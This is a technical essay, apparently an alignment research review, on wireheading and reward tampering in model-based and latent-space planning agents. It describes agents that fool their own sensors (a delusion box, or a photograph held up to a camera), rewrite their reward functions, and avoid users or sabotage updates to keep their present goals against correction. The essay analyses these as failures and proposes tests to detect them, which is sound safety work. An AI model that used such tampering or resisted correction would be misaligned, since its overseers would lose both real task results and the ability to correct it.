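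Once the agent has this model, blinding itself lowers its expected utility. The variable r is a delayed copy of s, so an agent that was looking during the previous step knows r for certain and earns 1. If it was blind during that step, it can still predict s from earlier observations, but the 1% chance of a disturbance reduces its expected utility to 0.99.

Longer blindness costs more because the rules carry each disturbance forward. A guess turns out wrong if an odd number of the disturbances that affect it have occurred. If n steps could have contributed one, the probability of a correct guess is

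(1 + 0.98ⁿ) / 2

The table follows from Hibbard's equations.

| Blind steps in a row | Steps that could affect the guess (n) | Expected utility of the next guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 57 | 0.66 |

If the agent is permanently blind, the value approaches 0.5, the same as for random guessing. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives 0.99 for an agent that keeps looking and 0.5 for a blind one. The 0.99 seems to be a slip, since the equations imply certainty, but the agent prefers to keep looking with either value.

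The agent can't compensate for what it can't see by inventing its own observations. Its history records that it used the switch, so under its model the invented values carry no information about r. An agent whose utility depended on observations would behave differently in the same world. If its utility were 1 whenever both visible values were true, it would get 1 on two of every seven steps in the usual cycle, but on every step with the switch on.

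In Hibbard's other example, the agent can see a variable and must predict its next value. The variable keeps each value for four steps and then takes a new random one. An agent that watches the variable predicts correctly on three steps in four and half the time on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a permanently blind agent.

### When observation pays

Hibbard's general explanation is that agents with model-based utilities must keep observing to sharpen their probabilities. This fits his examples, where utility comes from correct guesses and the agent cannot influence the hidden variables. The explanation is missing a step for an agent that is supposed to change the world.

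Suppose a robot's utility is the probability that the cup is on its spot, and each push puts it there 90% of the time. After one push, the expected utility is 0.9. If the robot then looks, and pushes again if the first push failed, the expected utility rises to 0.99. Looking without time for a second push would leave it at 0.9, because the robot has a 90% chance of seeing a success, with utility 1, and a 10% chance of seeing a failure, with utility 0. Using the delusion box to show itself a picture of the cup would also leave it at 0.9. A robot with no time for a second push would therefore have no reason to look or to use the delusion box.

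The agent also loses its motive to observe if the world is predictable enough. Without the 1% disturbance, the 0.98 in the formula becomes 1, and the agent guesses perfectly however long it stays blind. Hibbard acknowledges this for deterministic environments once the agent has an accurate model, and replies in his book that our universe is fundamentally random. A blind agent with an accurate model would still be doing its task, so the danger is mainly that the model seems accurate but is not, and the agent would no longer have a reason to check it.

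Hibbard also acknowledges that he argues from two examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids delusion. He notes that the specification is a prior assumption about the environment and can fail. In the three-variable world, "not observed" identifies r only because exactly one variable is hidden. If no variables or two were hidden, the phrase would not identify a single variable. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write better specifications, but he says the approach is impossible in an environment they know nothing about.

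### Utilities over states that still reward delusion

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave a short formal version of Hibbard's argument and showed where it can fail. They divide the state of the world into two parts. The inner state š covers things like the position on a chessboard. The delusion function d describes what happens to the reward signal before the agent receives it, so it covers any tampering with the sensor. They call a utility function inner-state-based if it ignores d:

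u(š, d) = u(š) for every š and d

Let B(š, d | a) be the probability that the agent gives to a state if it takes action a. The expected utility of the action is

V(a) = Σ B(š, d | a) · u(š, d) = Σ B(š | a) · u(š)

The second equality holds because u is the same for every d, so the probabilities of all delusions that go with one inner state add up. The delusion no longer appears in the value of the action. Tampering with the sensor can raise V only if it also leads to a better inner state. Everitt and Hutter call this result "no direct wireheading".

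The theorem is weaker than Hibbard's result in one respect. It covers an agent that takes a single action, so losing the sensor cannot harm any later decision. If two actions lead to the same inner state and one of them also disables the sensor, the agent is indifferent between them. It has no incentive to tamper, but unlike Hibbard's agent, it also has no incentive to keep the sensor working. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument applies to both.

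The condition that u ignores d is essential. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is the utility function

u_RL(š, d) = d(u′(š))

where u′ gives the reward that an honest judge would send. This is a function of the state of the world, but it measures the reward signal that arrives after any tampering. Suppose a chess agent in a bad position can play on, with a 20% chance of winning, or resign and set its sensor to report 1 permanently. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

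| Action | Utility over the board | Utility over the received signal (u_RL) |
|---|---|---|
| Play on | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Resign and alter the sensor | −1 | 1 |

Both utility functions take the same argument, and the agent may know the true state perfectly in both cases. Under u_RL, the agent can know that it has lost the game and altered its sensor, and that is still the best possible outcome. Similarly, an accurate world model represents both the fact that the cup is on its spot and the fact that the camera shows it there. Basing utility on the model therefore helps only if the function also depends on the right part of the model.

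Everitt and Hutter also prove an approximate version. If a change in the delusion alone never changes the utility by more than ε, the agent can gain at most ε by deluding itself. With ε = 0.1, the chess agent would not give up a won game to alter its sensor, but it might alter the sensor if doing so otherwise reduced its utility by less than 0.1. They suggest building such functions by applying one small function to every part of the agent's state representation and adding up the results. A delusion box that takes up a small part of the representation has little effect on the total. This approach assumes that the designer cares about all parts of the world about equally, which suits a goal such as the number of happy people better than the position of one cup.

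Someone still has to write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal states. Everitt and Hutter consider this the main drawback, especially when those states are as opaque as a neural network's.

### Learning the utility function from a reward

An agent could instead learn its utility function, treating rewards as evidence of what its designer wants. Everitt and Hutter show that this can reintroduce wireheading, even if every candidate utility function refers only to the inner state. In their example, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true function u₁, under which losing a game is worth −1, and 1/3 to a function u₂, under which losing is worth 1. Both functions assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can reach the losing position or the neutral one, and can make its sensor report any reward.

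If the agent loses and makes the sensor report 1, the evidence fits only u₂. The agent then becomes certain that losing is good and values the loss at 1, so it prefers losing to the neutral position. It has changed what it will believe about its goal, although neither candidate function assigns any value to a delusion.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid actions that make the expected rewards disagree with the agent's current beliefs about its goal. Before acting, the agent assigns probability 1/3 to losing being worth 1, but the altered sensor would report 1 with certainty, so the rule forbids altering it. Losing then has an expected value of (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, and the agent chooses the neutral position. With this rule, the designer doesn't have to list every way to tamper with a sensor, but the agent's predictions of rewards must agree with its beliefs about utility whenever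 the sensor is working properly. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that in general.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent might also tamper with the function that computes its reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, according to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues. In 2007 he was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. His solution, which the paper calls current-RF (reward function) optimisation, is to judge every plan by the agent's current reward function.

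*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the change for agents that plan with a model. Let S_i be the state at step i and Θ_i the parameters of the reward function at that step, which the agent can alter. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_i; Θ_i)

while a current-RF agent that is planning at step k maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_i; Θ_k)

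An agent whose utility function is defined on its world model simulates the states that would follow from a plan, then scores them all with the function's current parameters. If it predicts that it will rewrite the function to return 100 at every step, it still scores those steps with the current function.

This protects the function but not its input. Suppose a robot has ten steps, and its reward function gives a reward of 1 for each step at which the camera image shows the cup in its target position. Pushing the cup there takes two steps. Rewriting the function takes one step, and so does holding a photograph of the finished task in front of the lens. The table compares the total values.

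| Plan | Ordinary agent | Current-RF agent | Utility over the cup's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the cup | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the function to pay 100 per step | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold up the photograph | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The ordinary agent rewrites its reward function. The current-RF agent does not, but it holds up the photograph because its current reward function would give the resulting images the maximum reward. Only the agent whose utility depends on the cup's position pushes the cup. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) therefore claims only that current-RF optimisation avoids tampering with the reward function. A designer who also wants to prevent tampering with the function's inputs has to combine current-RF optimisation with a function that depends on the right part of the state.

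Hibbard proved a related result in 2012. An agent that judges changes to itself by its current utility function will not replace that function if the environment cannot read or write its program, the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof works for any utility function, so an agent would also keep a badly chosen one.

That stability can put the agent in conflict with its users. In an example from the 2019 paper on reward tampering, the agent's initial reward function leads it to gather rocks in a world that also contains diamonds. The current-RF agent gathers rocks and stays away from the user and the function's parameters so that nothing changes its goal. It avoids them because it expects its later self to act on whatever function is then in place. The paper also describes an agent that plans as though it will keep following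 the present function even if that function is changed, and so has no incentive to protect it.

### Models that predict well but get the utility wrong

Hibbard's agent chooses its model for brevity and for how well it predicts observations, but its utility may depend on parts of the model that those observations do not determine. Critics raised this objection to a similar proposal, Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, which also aims to stop an agent from hacking its input channel by giving it preferences about the environment itself. When a model is only an approximation, choosing it for how well it predicts observations does not guarantee that it gets the utility right.

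The objection has force even when the predictions are perfect, as a small change to Hibbard's example shows. Suppose the world really follows these rules:

s_t = not (r_{t−1} xor v_{t−1}) with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01

r_t = not s_{t−1}

v_t = not r_{t−1}

The hidden variable r is now always the opposite of what it was in the original world, but s and v behave as before. Any given history of observations is equally probable under both sets of rules, so the agent chooses the shorter set, which is the original one. It guesses that r equals the last s it saw, calculates a utility of 1 at every step, and is wrong every time. It has no reason to use the delusion box, and more observations don't correct its error.

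Hibbard accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, but he replies in the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, it may mistake a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. This is a fair answer for errors that affect predictions, since the agent may discover them if it survives. It does not cover the altered example, where the model never makes a bad prediction.

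In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard adds that even a good model is an approximation, because the agent has limited experience and computing power. The utility function built on it therefore only approximates what the designer intended. He recommends that the agent recompute the model and the utility function as its experience and resources grow. That would correct many errors, but it conflicts with agents' tendency to preserve their goals. The agent may do better under its present utility function if it prevents the update, so it might remove the updating procedure from its own program.

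Hibbard proposes separating learning from acting as one way to address this conflict. A first agent builds a model from records of people interacting with the world and with many simpler agents, and takes no action except reporting the result. A second agent then acts on a utility function computed from that model. The first agent's objective doesn't depend on what the model implies for anyone's utility, so the agent has no incentive to distort the model. But it still chooses the model by how well the model fits the records and how short it is, so it would also choose the wrong rules in the altered example.

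## Whether latent-space rewards prevent wireheading

A planner with a learned world model resembles the agents that theorists designed to avoid wireheading, in that it predicts the results of its actions and scores those predictions itself, without an external reward signal. Everitt and Hutter relate the difference between reward-seeking and utility-maximising agents to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user the most pleasant delusions but leaves them useless to the real world. A reward-seeking agent would enter the machine, while an agent with a utility function over the state of the world would stay out. A latent-space agent could do either, depending on what its latents describe.

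### The photograph test

Suppose a robot has to push a cup 40 cm to a target position, and a print of the designer's photograph of the finished task lies within reach. If the robot holds the print in front of its camera, the camera produces exactly the goal image, although the cup hasn't moved. The table applies this test to four designs.

| Design | What it predicts | What it scores | Does the photograph pay? |
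|---|---|---|---|
| Frame policy, such as RIG | Future reward, learned from past attempts | The latent of the current frame | Yes, once the robot has tried it |
| Frame planner, such as LeWorldModel | The latents of future frames | The last predicted latent's distance from the goal embedding | Yes, if the model predicts what the print does to the image |
| Belief planner | The hidden state, inferred from all past actions and images | A distance or probability computed from that belief | It depends on the model and on how the designer states the goal |
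| Probe planner | A named variable, such as the cup's position | The variable's distance from a target value | It depends on what the probe reads |

### Why a better encoder does not help

A frame policy receives the reward

R(o) = −‖e(o) − e(g)‖

where o is the current image, g is the goal photograph and e is the encoder. With the encoder and the goal fixed, R depends only on o. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function of the same kind, computed from observations alone, and this is why it uses the delusion box. However good the encoder is, it gives the same latent to the same image, so the print earns as much as the scene it shows.

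The print can even yield more reward than finishing the task. After the robot has pushed the cup into place, its arm is probably in a different pose from the one in the photograph, and the light may have changed. The embedding of the real image is then some distance from the goal embedding. The print reproduces the arm's pose and the light along with the cup, so its distance is zero.

A frame planner minimises ‖ẑ_H − e(g)‖², where ẑ_H is the predicted latent of the final frame. Its predictor may use earlier frames and actions, and could in principle track the cup behind the print, but the objective depends only on what the final frame shows. An accurate model therefore predicts a perfect score for raising the print.

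Current planners would often fail to find this plan. A model trained without examples of a print near the lens may predict its effect badly. LeWorldModel's search starts from random actions covering 25 simulator steps, which are unlikely to pick up a sheet of paper and centre it in front of a camera. A half-raised print also hides part of the table, so the distance probably rises before it falls. But all of these obstacles become smaller as models and searches improve.

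A real print has edges and glare, and an encoder may react to them. A second camera would force the robot to use two prints, and an encoder that processes several seconds of video would register the robot putting up the print, at least while that moment was still in the video. These measures make the trick harder and may be worth having, but the reward still depends only on sensor data.

The photograph also falls outside the guarantee of Klindt and colleagues that an encoder can recover the true variables up to rotation. If "cup on its spot" and "print in front of the lens" produce the same image, an encoder must give them the same latent. A rotation would keep the two states distinct, so exact recovery is impossible for this pair. If the training data contain no prints, the theorem can still hold, because it excludes states of zero probability, but then it doesn't cover the state the planner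 is searching for.

### A belief about the cup

A belief planner keeps a running estimate of the state, based on every action and image so far. Suppose the robot has just seen the cup 40 cm away and gives a probability of 2% to its being on its spot. The next image shows the cup on its spot. If the model expects this image 90% of the time when the cup is there and 0.1% of the time when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

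(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.95

A model that accounts for the robot having just raised a print predicts the same image wherever the cup is. The two likelihoods are then equal, so the probability stays at 2%. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, when he updates his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

Whether a belief planner wireheads also depends on how it forecasts its own beliefs. Designers train a JEPA to predict the encoder's next output, and a belief planner could learn the same way. If raising the print makes the encoder wrongly assign a 95% probability to the cup being at the goal, an accurate predictor will forecast that 95%, and the planner will raise the print. A planner that instead predicts the cup's position, given that nothing has pushed the cup, will forecast 2%.

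A disagreement between these two numbers is a useful warning of self-delusion. If a robot's beliefs are consistent, the average belief it expects to hold after looking equals the belief it holds beforehand. In Everitt and Hutter's example, deciding to look inside a fridge should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, although seeing milk should. Self-delusion is like deciding to look inside while putting a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

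They use the principle to protect beliefs about the utility function. In the cup example, a planner could reject any plan expected to raise its belief from 2% to 95% unless the plan includes a push that explains the change. The check works only if the 2% comes from a model that still represents the cup behind the print.

### Two models with the same predictions

Learning to predict images doesn't guarantee such a model. Consider two world models that both track whether the print is up:

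- The scene model has one variable for the cup's position. Raising the print changes the predicted image and leaves this variable alone.
- The picture model has one variable for the position at which the cup appears and another for a stored position. Raising the print saves the first value in the second and moves the apparent cup to its spot. Lowering the print restores the saved value.

In the scene model, pushes change the cup's position. In the picture model, pushes change the apparent position while the print is down and the stored position while it is up. The two models therefore predict the same images for every sequence of actions.

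| With the print up and the cup 40 cm away | Scene model | Picture model |
|---|---|---|
| Variable that normally matches the cup's position | 40 cm away | On the spot |
| Predicted image | Cup on the spot | Cup on the spot |
| Predicted image after lowering the print | Cup 40 cm away | Cup 40 cm away |

A utility function defined on the variable in the first row passes the photograph test under the scene model and fails it under the picture model. The scene model is simpler, since one rule for pushing covers every case, so Hibbard's preference for short programs would favour it. A neural network trained on prediction error may also tend towards simpler solutions, but both models have the same prediction error.

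The recordings could make matters worse if the print always stays up until the end, because a model can then discard information about the cup as soon as the print hides it and still predict every later image. Hibbard's example agent avoids this kind of gap by briefly blinding itself and then looking again. A robot would need recordings in which a print goes up, the cup is moved, and the print comes down again. Its model would also need enough memory to connect the images from before the print went up with those from after it came down.

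Even the scene model can fail the test if the goal is the latent of an image, because a belief latent is likely to describe how the table looks as well as where things are. Suppose an arm out of pose adds 1 to the squared distance from the goal embedding, and the misplaced cup behind the print adds 0.5. The print makes the arm appear to be in pose, so using it leaves a squared distance of 0.5, while finishing the task with the arm out of pose leaves 1. The print therefore earns more reward, although the latent correctly records that the cup has not moved. To avoid this, the designer has to specify the goal only as a position of the cup.

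### Reading the cup's position with a probe

With a probe planner, the designer states the goal in that way, by training a probe on examples with measured cup positions and choosing a target position. The planner then minimises the difference between the probe's reading and the target. Singh used this kind of objective in TwoRoom, where it worked much better than latent distance. But Singh's probe read the latents of single frames, so a picture of the dot in the right place would have given the same reading as the dot itself. Naming the variable is therefore not enough to pass the test.

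A probe on a belief latent can do better, but ordinary training data may not make it do so. Suppose the latent contains both the cup's true position x and the position y at which it appears in the image. As long as no training example includes a print, x and y are always equal, so every reading of the form

wx + (1 − w)y

fits the data equally well. If x and y have the same scale, ridge regression, a standard method that prefers small weights, gives each of them a weight of one half. When the robot raises the print with the cup 40 cm from its spot, the probe reads 20 cm. The robot has halved its error without touching the cup.

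Labelled examples with the print raised would resolve the ambiguity, because only x would then match the measured position. But the designer has to think of the trick first, and the same ambiguity could return with a mirror, a screen or a sticker on the lens unless the model represents all of these similarly.

### Tying a goal to a learned model

In chess, a designer knows the environment completely and can write a utility function directly in terms of the model. For the physical world, Hibbard relies on the agent to match a specification to its learned model. The specification can include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. A specification of a person might consist of a name, address, physical description and pictures. Hibbard assumes a matching algorithm exists but doesn't work out its details.

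A goal embedding does only part of what that algorithm does. The encoder puts the goal photograph into the model's own terms without labels or a search, but the resulting point in the latent space doesn't specify which object the designer cares about or whether the image has to come from the real scene. In Hibbard's scheme, a picture of a person helps the agent find that person in its model, and the utility then depends on something about the person, such as health. A latent-distance reward instead requires the robot to reproduce the picture.

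Even a goal correctly defined in terms of a model can become undefined when the model changes. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, its utility function no longer refers to anything.

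De Blanc's partial solution translates the utility function from the old model to the new one. Let U be the utility function over the old model's states, and let φ map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. Translating a state, applying an action in the other model and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as applying the action directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. A search adjusts both maps to minimize the total disagreement.

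He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the squares beside them to the two old inner squares. It matched the new middle square to each old inner square with a probability of about one half. Only the right end kept a utility of 1, as one would hope. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would have given the middle square a utility of about 0.5, so a translation can make a goal vague even if it was exact in the old model.

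De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also uses only the structure of the two models, not any labels people have given their states. It could translate a goal from the picture model to the scene model, but if the original goal referred to the apparent cup, the translated goal would too. De Blanc starts with a model that programmers built by hand and understand, whereas a robot with a learned encoder has no such model.

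Defining utility on observations avoids the crisis, because observations keep their form when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the environment and the agent may manipulate a stand-in for them. A goal photograph is a goal defined on observations. The system can encode the photograph again after an encoder update, but a print in front of the lens still satisfies the goal. A print need not satisfy a goal stated as the cup's position, but that goal requires a new translation or a newly trained probe whenever the model changes.

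### LeCun's cost module

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed building agents around a world model and a cost module, only part of which is fixed. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts future states, and the cost module gives each state an "energy", with lower values for better states. When the agent plans, it looks for the actions with the lowest total energy. The energy of a state s is

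C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), with IC(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s)

Each intrinsic cost IC_i represents a built-in drive, such as avoiding damage or staying upright, and u_i is its weight. TC is a learned critic that predicts future intrinsic costs. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

How well this agent would handle the photograph depends on its perception module. LeCun writes the state estimate as a function of the current sensor data, which by itself would make the agent a frame planner. He also gives the agent a short-term memory and a world model that estimates missing information, so a designer could build a belief planner from the same parts.

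An agent can lower its energy in other ways even when its intrinsic costs are fixed. A module called the configurator sets the weights u_i on these costs so that the agent can focus on different subgoals. Suppose a robot's damage term is 10 and its hunger term is 1. With weights of one half each, the total is 5.5. Moving all the weight to hunger lowers the total to 1, although the robot is just as damaged. A designer who trained the configurator to reduce total energy would therefore reward it for lowering the weight on unsolved problems.

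LeCun also notes that gradients of the cost can flow back through the perception module, for learning as well as planning. If these gradients update the module's weights, it could learn to represent states as low-cost, much as an encoder can learn to map every image to the goal's latent representation.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a cost function can be bad even if it never changes. LeCun suggests drives such as enjoying the company and happiness of people but gives few details, so Byrnes imagines how designers might build them. In his example, people label video frames for whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. The designers train a network to predict the labels, freeze it, and put it into the cost module. The agent discovers that films of happy people also lower its cost, so it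 starts making them. While editing, it finds that certain odd textures produce an exceptionally low cost, and it plays a film containing them in a loop.

A latent distance cannot fall below zero, so no fake can score better than a perfect match with the goal, whereas a network that scores happiness may rate a strange texture above every real scene. The critic adds a second source of error. It must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its experience, and a search for low-cost plans will favour those whose cost it underestimates.

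A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that LeCun's cost module receives latents instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the errors but would not remove them, and that people would then have to label latents they could not interpret. He also asked how an immutable cost could work with latents that keep changing as the world model learns. One suggestion in the comments was to slow the world model's learning enough for the cost module and people's understanding of the system to keep up. In goal-reaching agents, a slowly updated copy of the encoder reduces the same mismatch, but it also slows adaptation and does not solve the problem with the films.

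LeCun presents his paper as a vision rather than a technical design, and much of this criticism concerns parts he left open. Byrnes accepts that a suitable cost function is probably possible, since people are sometimes kind and their brains must have some mechanism for it. He thinks researchers should find such a cost function before building the rest of the agent.

### When an agent has a motive to tamper

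Like current-RF optimisation, a fixed cost function removes a planner's motive to change that function. Hibbard uses himself as an example. His model of the world predicts that if he became addicted to methamphetamine, he would stop valuing his health and his family. He judges that future by what he values now, so he avoids the drug.

The same reasoning applies to a frame planner that could replace the designer's photograph with a picture of the table as it is. The planner compares its predictions with the goal embedding it already has, so swapping the photographs would not bring any predicted latent closer to that embedding. A frame policy lacks this protection, because if the system computed later rewards from the new photograph, the swap would earn high rewards and training would reinforce it.

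For a frame planner, the danger is the print rather than the files, so making the cost function harder to change would not help.

In another post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes gives a reason why some agents might leave the print alone even if they understood what it would do. These agents cannot use their reward function to evaluate imagined events. Instead, they learn from experience which concepts in their world model predict reward, and then plan to bring about those things. Such an agent can have a weak drive to wirehead, where it wants more reward if other things are equal, or a strong one, where it wants only reward. Byrnes expects the weak drive to be more likely.

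Byrnes's argument depends on how learning assigns credit. These agents change what they value only when a reward differs from their prediction. Suppose a robot has already learned that a cup on its spot predicts reward. When it later discovers that a certain camera image predicts the same reward, there is no prediction error, so the image gains no value of its own. As a counterargument, Byrnes notes that learning may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts, and the camera image is much closer to sensory input than the cup is.

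A latent-distance planner would not benefit from this order of learning, because it can score any frame it predicts, including one it has never seen. Once its model can predict the photograph's effect, the photograph gets a perfect score, however long the robot has practised pushing cups. Learned values might therefore be safer here than a computed distance, but an agent that cares about its present aims has a reason to sabotage the process that keeps correcting them. Byrnes calls the whole arrangement "just awful" for this and other reasons.

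### Testing for tampering

Common benchmarks for latent planners cannot show whether an agent would use the photograph. In Push-T and TwoRoom, the simulator draws the image directly, and the agent controls only the pusher or the dot. Because the agent cannot interfere with the camera, its success rate is not evidence for or against wireheading.

Some agents with other kinds of reward have changed what a camera records. One planner that compared pixels moved its arm out of view, and an agent trained on human judgements put its hand between the camera and the object. Neither agent used a latent goal, but both cases suggest that optimisation can find such tricks without a sophisticated plan.

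A direct test would add two movable prints to a simulated table, one of the goal photograph and one of an unrelated picture. If the agent raised the goal print to the camera much more often than the other, clumsiness would be an unlikely explanation. For every attempt, the researchers would record the latent distance, the cup's true position and whether a print covered the lens. They could also replace the learned predictor with the simulator, as You and colleagues did in TwoRoom. If a frame planner ignored the goal print with the learned predictor but used it with the simulator, only inaccurate predictions would have kept it from wireheading.

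The result is harder to predict for a belief planner, because its prediction loss does not determine whether it learns the scene model or the picture model. Researchers could test which one a network had learned before letting it plan. They would train a probe for the cup's position on examples without prints, raise the print, move the cup behind it and check the probe's output again. If the output followed the cup, the probe would be tracking the scene. If it stayed at the position shown in the photograph, a planner using the probe would have an incentive to reach for the print.
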